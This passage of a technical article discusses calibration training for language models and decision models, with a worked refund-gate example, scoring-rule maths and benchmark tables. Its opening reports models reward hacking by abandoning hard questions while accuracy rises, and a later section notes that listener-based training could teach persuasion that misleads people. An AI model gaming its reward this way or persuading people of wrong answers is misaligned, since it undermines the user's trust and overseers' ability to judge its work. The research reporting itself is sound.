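With double weight, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. The same reward did almost no damage on BigMath, another maths dataset. Damani and colleagues saw no hacking when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, so finding no hacking on one dataset doesn't show that a reward is safe. Partial hacking is easy to miss because overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on a growing share of hard questions.

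A strict gate would have escalated most answers with less than a 50% chance of being correct anyway, so the retailer might not notice the change at first. But the model would stop learning to solve those claims, and the experiment shows losses on easy questions too.

A reward scheme that meets the condition removes the incentive to answer wrongly, but it may still train the model poorly. A model trained with one such scheme, which penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, answered only 33% of the easiest DeepMath questions correctly. Schemes that meet the condition can also favour either overconfidence or underconfidence, and the models in the experiments mostly leaned in the direction their reward favoured.

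### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated RLCR on three models, training them on maths and testing them on six sets of reasoning and factual questions. This table combines their results with those of Damani and colleagues. Every figure comes from tasks unlike those used in training, and each arrow points from the result with the right-or-wrong reward to the result with RLCR.

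| Model | Trained on | Tested by | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Damani | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | Damani | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | Damani | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Damani | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | Lee and Lee | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | Lee and Lee | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
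| Llama-8B | Maths | Lee and Lee | 0.53 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

Calibration error fell by about half in every row. Discrimination also improved, but the gain ranged from 0.18 down to 0.04. With an AUROC of 0.54, the model had mostly learned to be less confident in general, much as Hathidara's agent learned the base rate. A retailer with checked claims could get that improvement by recalibrating the model's scores, without training the model. In Lee and Lee's experiments, RLCR also lowered the Llama model's accuracy on maths by 7 points, though the other two models lost 2 points or less.

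Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model state a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. The model loses reward for any gap between the two numbers when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. On unfamiliar tasks, this lowered calibration error further, from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, and recovered some of the lost accuracy. AUROC stayed at 0.54.

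The extra penalties may explain this pattern, because they let a model get a higher reward by understating its confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest average reward by stating about 0.58. Understating confidence helps a model that is overconfident on new tasks, but it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

A separate classifier can be better at ranking when new cases resemble the training data. On maths, Damani and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR, and Lee and Lee found 0.72 compared with 0.58 using the same base model. On unfamiliar tasks the order reversed in both studies, and the classifiers' AUROCs fell to 0.55 and 0.51. A retailer whose claims rarely change might therefore get more from a classifier trained on its own records, but would have to retrain it when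 it started selling furniture. The models trained in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the gains could be larger or smaller for the models that most companies rent.

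## Should calibration training aim at programs or at people?

A developer who trains a model to state its confidence has to decide whether that confidence is for a program or an employee, because they use it differently. A program with one threshold works properly only if the confidence in each claim falls on the correct side. The program can distinguish 0.949 from 0.951 and use a probability for every option, and the answer's tone doesn't affect it. An employee would probably treat 0.93 and 0.95 as the same number, react to the wording, and want to know why the model is unsure.

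### Scoring rules as averages over thresholds

The retailer's gate can waste $5 on reviewing a decision that was right, or $95 by acting on a wrong one instead of reviewing it. Divided by $100, these losses are 0.05 and 0.95, or 1 − c and c for a threshold c of 0.95. The same scaling works for any threshold, so the loss at threshold c is

- 1 − c if the decision is right and its confidence is below c
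- c if the decision is wrong and its confidence is c or higher
- 0 otherwise.

In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of such losses over all thresholds:

score = ∫ (from c = 0 to 1) w(c) × loss at c dc

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, w(c) = 2. For example, a correct decision with a stated confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 1 − c at every threshold c above 0.6. Integrating these losses with the weight of 2 gives (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16.

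A model can therefore improve its Brier score without changing what the retailer does. This table shows what happens when a claim's confidence rises slightly.

| Change in confidence | Brier score if the decision is right | Brier score if it is wrong | Effect at the retailer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.070 better | 0.130 worse | None, since an employee reviews it either way |
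| 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.002 better | 0.038 worse | Saves $5 if right, costs $95 if wrong |

For a right decision, training on the Brier score rewards the useless change 35 times as much as the useful one.

Suppose two models make identical decisions on 1,000 claims but rate their confidence differently.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on 600 clear claims (98% right) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
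| Confidence on 200 routine claims (90% right) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Confidence on 200 unclear claims (60% right) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.079 | 0.086 |
| Cost with a threshold of 0.95 | $4,200 | $3,200 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, but it costs the retailer $1,000 more. It gives clear and routine claims the same score, so the gate acts on both. Model B is badly overconfident about the unclear claims, but this does no harm because the score it gives them, 0.80, is still below the threshold.

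### Accuracy only where it changes a decision

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed decision calibration, a requirement that takes the consumer into account. It starts with a known set of consumers, each with its own loss function. Each consumer takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the model's probabilities, and that expected loss must match, on average, the actual loss.

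At the retailer's gate, a review costs $5 whatever the outcome, so only the accepted claims matter. The retailer expects 32 errors among 800 accepted claims with Model A and 12 among 600 with Model B, and both predictions are correct. Both models therefore meet the requirement of decision calibration, which lets the retailer predict its costs but doesn't show which model is cheaper.

Suppose a second team uses the same scores for claims where an error costs only $20, which makes its threshold 0.75. With Model B, this team would accept all 1,000 claims, expecting 72 errors but getting 112. Model B is decision calibrated for the original gate but not for both consumers together.

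Decision calibration is more useful when there are many options. Suppose a program sends each message to one of ten departments, using a model's probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth. There are 92,378 possible sets of probabilities, and full calibration requires every one of them to match the actual frequencies. Zhao and colleagues note that the number of labelled cases needed for this can grow exponentially with the number of options. They prove that decision calibration needs far fewer if each consumer chooses among a limited number of actions. Their correction improved decisions on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a standard image collection.

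*TypedBench* (2026), a test for decision models, measures the value of calibration in money, as the difference between the cost of always taking the most likely option and the cost of taking the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a retailer loses $40 when it pays an invalid claim and $200 when it rejects a valid one, because the customer leaves. If a claim has a 30% chance of being valid, rejecting it is more likely to be correct but costs $60 on average, while paying costs $28, so using the probability saves $32. If the model estimated 30% but the true chance was 10%, paying would cost $36 on average and rejecting $20, so the retailer would lose $16 by relying on the estimate.

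### Training for what readers believe

People and programs read confidence differently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which for multiple-choice questions came from its token probabilities.

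Readers overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence. A program that reads only a number avoids this problem, but it can create the same problem for employees if it passes them a claim with a long, fluent explanation.

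In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on a listener's reactions. One model answers a question, and a second model, playing the listener, accepts or rejects the answer. Training favours answers that are right and accepted, or wrong and rejected. The trained models hedged more on doubtful answers and used details or a firm tone when they were right. When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones, and about as many right answers.

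*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a more detailed reward. The model, Llama 2 7B, writes a passage with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward is higher when those probabilities are better. In tests with simulated and human readers, forecasts based on these passages were better calibrated than forecasts based on passages from models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

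LACIE treats the listener much like a gate, since the outcome depends only on whether the listener accepts the answer. Band and colleagues base the reward on the probabilities a reader assigns, so an improvement in those probabilities counts even if it wouldn't change a decision. The choice between training for one threshold and training for all of them therefore applies to human readers as well as programs.

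Both methods depend on a simulated reader, which a model might learn to satisfy without helping real people. The human tests make this less worrying, but a doctor and a patient may still draw different conclusions from "this is probably harmless".

### Models built for programs

Decision models send their output to a program, so they have no reader to persuade. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the program supplies the facts of a case and a question with a fixed list of options, and the model returns only a probability for each option. For a refund claim, the whole output might be "pay 0.93, reject 0.07".

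The start-up TypeSafe AI released the first widely discussed one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. TypeSafe trained it with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the goal is for answers given a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. The profile adds that TypeSafe's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, earlier worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tends to favour confident answers.

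How RLCD works is less clear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes RLCD's reward as a proper scoring rule, used in place of a reward model that approximates human preferences. Tang and Zheng report that TypeSafe has not published the reward. *UniJev* (2026) lists several open versions of RLCD that differ in their rewards and in how they update the model, so the name refers more to a goal than to a specific procedure.

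Competitors soon followed. On 1 October, Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two open models, Clef and the smaller Clef-flash, and a service for training decision models on a company's own data. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026) reported Cloudflare's claim that its models beat Jev on several tests. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released a 27-billion-parameter model called Decider. Like StartLux's models without reasoning, Decider can interpret early parts of the prompt in light of later ones, such as the list of options.

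Zhuang and colleagues at StartLux compared these models on DecisionPivot, the company's own test, which is mostly pairs of cases that differ in one detail that changes the answer. The last column shows how often a model got both cases in a pair right. Clef's figure in that column is the average of its published results for each kind of task.

| | Calibration error (percentage points) | Both cases right |
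|---|---|---|
| StartLux 27B, with reasoning when unsure | 5.2 | 87% |
| StartLux 27B, without reasoning | 5.1 | 75% |
| Perplexity Decider | 8.9 | 70% |
| Jev | 13.8 | 31% |
| Clef | 19.3 | 25% |

StartLux has an obvious interest in this ranking, and the test favours models that can work through several steps. Clef looks far better in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). On the 832 questions where it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, that probability averaged 96.6%, and 96.6% of the answers were right. Clef-flash was overconfident at lower probabilities. When it gave an answer a probability between 80% and 90%, the average was 86%, but only 80% of the answers were right. Between 60% and 70%, the average was 65%, but only 50% were right.

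*MMDM* (2026) also compared five decision models and found Perplexity's model and Jev the best calibrated and Microsoft's Decision-1 the worst. In one case, a program draws three records at random from nine, one of which lacks a review stamp. The chance that all three are complete is 6/9, or 0.67, but Decision-1 gave it 0.754. Software set to proceed at a threshold of 0.75 would have gone ahead by mistake. Another model, Open-Jev, was right about 87% of the time when its confidence averaged 97%. *MMDM* therefore warns that a threshold that is reliable for one model may be too low for another.

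### How much does the special training add?

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, so their conclusions are provisional. They found no evidence that Jev's special output format makes decisions more accurate than reading option probabilities from an ordinary language model. In the closest comparison, with the same base model and training data, both approaches scored 0.761. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and price. It usually responded in 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, and several studies reported fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of leading models.

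Jev's calibration varied with the task. In a study that used Jev to code descriptions of road crashes, its probabilities implied that the target features were present 4.8% of the time, while human readers found them 2.7% of the time. In a study of detecting misbehaviour by AI systems, Jev's calibration error was 0.047 on the pooled data, but the median for individual datasets was 0.168. Pooling the data partly cancelled out overconfidence on some datasets and underconfidence on others. A company that runs one gate on one kind of case should expect an error closer to 0.168.

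Training for programs doesn't remove the problem of wording, either. Even though tone doesn't affect a program, a label can still affect the model that supplies its numbers. When researchers swapped the names of two options, "yes" and "no", but kept their written definitions, Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581.

Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that can recover part of the benefit. It divides a model's raw scores for the options by a single number, fitted on labelled cases, before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found that this lowered calibration error for nearly every model and task, though the decision models still had errors of 0.031 to 0.105 on social-science tasks. For some models whose confidence carried little information,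 the best correction was to flatten the probabilities as far as the method allowed. This improved calibration but left a gate with little information for deciding which answers to act on.

A model can be well calibrated and still have few answers that a program can safely accept. Zhuang and colleagues' smallest reasoning model, with 4 billion parameters, had a calibration error of only 3.7 percentage points on cases like those in its training data. But to keep errors below 5%, a gate could accept just 2% of its answers, because the model made too many mistakes when it answered confidently without reasoning. The gate could accept about half the answers from the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models.

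### The case for training on one threshold

Models A and B show why a developer might train for a known threshold. A model has limited capacity, and the retailer gains nothing when the model learns to tell 60% confidence from 70%. Training could instead focus on separating claims just below 95% from those just above.

StartLux tried a compromise. Its reinforcement learning method, RLCD², teaches a model to reason before it decides. The reward is

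reward = score after reasoning − score before reasoning − penalty for excess length

The score is a proper scoring rule with the weights

w(c) = 0.5 + 36c⁷(1 − c)

Half of the weight is spread evenly over all thresholds, and the other half is concentrated around 0.8 to 0.9. The weight is 2.2 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.64 at 0.5, so a small error in confidence near 0.9 counts about three and a half times as much as the same error near 0.5. A model still scores best on average by reporting honest probabilities, whatever its confidence, because every threshold has some weight.

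Zhuang and colleagues compared these weights with the Brier score on their 4-billion-parameter model, using the same length limit for both.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | After temperature scaling | DecisionPivot, both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 9.0 | 3.1 | 60.4% |
| Brier score | 74.7% | 7.0 | 3.1 | 53.8% |
| Extra weight on high thresholds | 74.6% | 6.3 | 2.4 | 52.9% |

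The extra weight improved calibration slightly and made little difference to accuracy. Both versions did worse on DecisionPivot because the length penalty discouraged long calculations. The company's released models have a looser limit. RLCD²'s main benefit was shorter reasoning. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of reasoning that finished within the limit from 46% to 94%.

This is weak support for aiming at a threshold. The comparison covers one small model and doesn't show whether a gate at 0.9 would have made better decisions. It also doesn't test a reward with all its weight at one threshold, where the potential gains and risks are larger.

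### The case against

Costs change, and a model trained for the old costs may do worse than an ordinary calibrated model. If an error costs the retailer $20 instead of $100, its threshold falls to 0.75. Model A then costs $1,640 per 1,000 claims and Model B costs $2,240, because the gate now acts on the unclear claims that Model B rated at 0.80. Model B's overconfidence about these claims did no harm at the old threshold. The same happens if a second consumer with a threshold of 0.75 starts to use the scores.

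As with a single confidence target, a reward based on one threshold gives the model no incentive to state an exact probability. A right decision gets the same reward at a confidence of 0.951 as at 0.999, so scores could easily bunch just above the threshold. The retailer then couldn't rely on a stricter threshold of 0.99 for $500 refunds.

Learning may also be harder. A model that rates every claim between 0.6 and 0.7 gets no extra reward for raising its rating from 0.60 to 0.70 on a claim that is 98% likely to be true, even though the new rating is closer to the true probability. With the Brier score, each step towards the true probability raises the expected reward.

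Rewarding decisions directly can also push probabilities to extremes. In a separate experiment, Zhuang and colleagues added terms for correct decisions to a proper scoring rule. Calibration error fell from 5.1 to 3.9 percentage points, but the raw probabilities became more extreme, and the temperature needed to correct them rose from 1.37 to 1.60. They note that the added terms aren't proper scoring rules on their own, so honest probabilities may no longer earn the highest expected reward.

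### The case for training for people

Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Calibration to Collaboration* that research on LLM uncertainty should focus more on human users. They examined 40 methods and criticised three common practices. Researchers test on questions unlike those people ask a model. They usually measure only uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge, and ignore uncertainty that more knowledge wouldn't remove, such as that caused by an ambiguous request. They also optimise measures that may not reflect whether people make better decisions.

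All three criticisms apply to programs too. The retailer needs tests on refund claims, not trivia. If a customer's message is ambiguous, the program should ask a question instead of calling a stronger model. Model A has a better Brier score but leads to a higher bill. Devic and colleagues make a strong case for designing uncertainty around an actual decision, but their case for choosing people over programs is weaker.

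The better reason to keep people in mind is that many gates send their hardest cases to a person. Rao (2026), who works at the software company Persistent Systems, notes in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers* that an ordinary model's text often contains the reasoning behind its conclusion, while decision models skip that text to save time. An employee who receives only "pay 0.93, reject 0.07" has to work through the case from the beginning.

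Training mainly for readers could teach a model to be persuasive if the reward depends on whether people accept an answer. LACIE guards against this by penalising wrong answers that the listener accepts, but that requires a record of which answers are right. Any remaining weakness would be hard to notice, because the people the model misled would feel confident. Hedged prose is also a poor input for a gate, since "I am fairly sure" can't be compared exactly with a threshold such as 0.95.

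### One probability for every consumer

A developer can avoid some of this conflict by training the model to produce one honest probability and then presenting it differently to each consumer. *RLMF*, a method from researchers at Google and Yale, works in this order. It first trains the model's confidence scores, then turns them into wording that suits the context. A refund claim might produce these outputs:

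| Consumer | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Payment program | pay 0.93, reject 0.07 |
| Employee | "Probably valid. The order number matches, but the receipt could mean 3 November or 11 March." |
| Customer | "We are checking the date on your receipt." |

The retailer then has only one probability to calibrate and audit, and it can change a phrase without retraining the model or moving the threshold. Steyvers and colleagues found that changing the wording of explanations brought readers' beliefs closer to the model's confidence, which suggests that this approach can work.

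The wording the employee reads has to come from the number the program uses. If the retailer asked the model separately for a number and a label, the two ratings might be nearly unrelated, as Ghosh and colleagues found with small models. The program might then escalate a claim as doubtful while the employee reads that the model is certain.

A single probability doesn't show why the model is unsure, so the system also has to pass on a short reason, and someone has to check that it is the actual reason.

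Changing how a score is presented also can't fix one that ranks cases badly. Model A gives clear and routine claims the same probability, so no wording or threshold can separate them. If the retailer has enough labelled claims, it could train the model further, with extra weight around the thresholds it uses and some weight everywhere else. This makes sense for a company that trains a model for its own gate, perhaps with a service like Cloudflare's. A vendor with thousands of customers doesn't know their thresholds, so an even weighting is a safer default.

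The retailer needs to test separately how employees interpret the words. Before employees check a claim, it could ask them how likely they think the claim is to be valid. If claims marked "probably valid" are valid 93% of the time but employees assume 70%, the retailer should change the phrase, not the probability.
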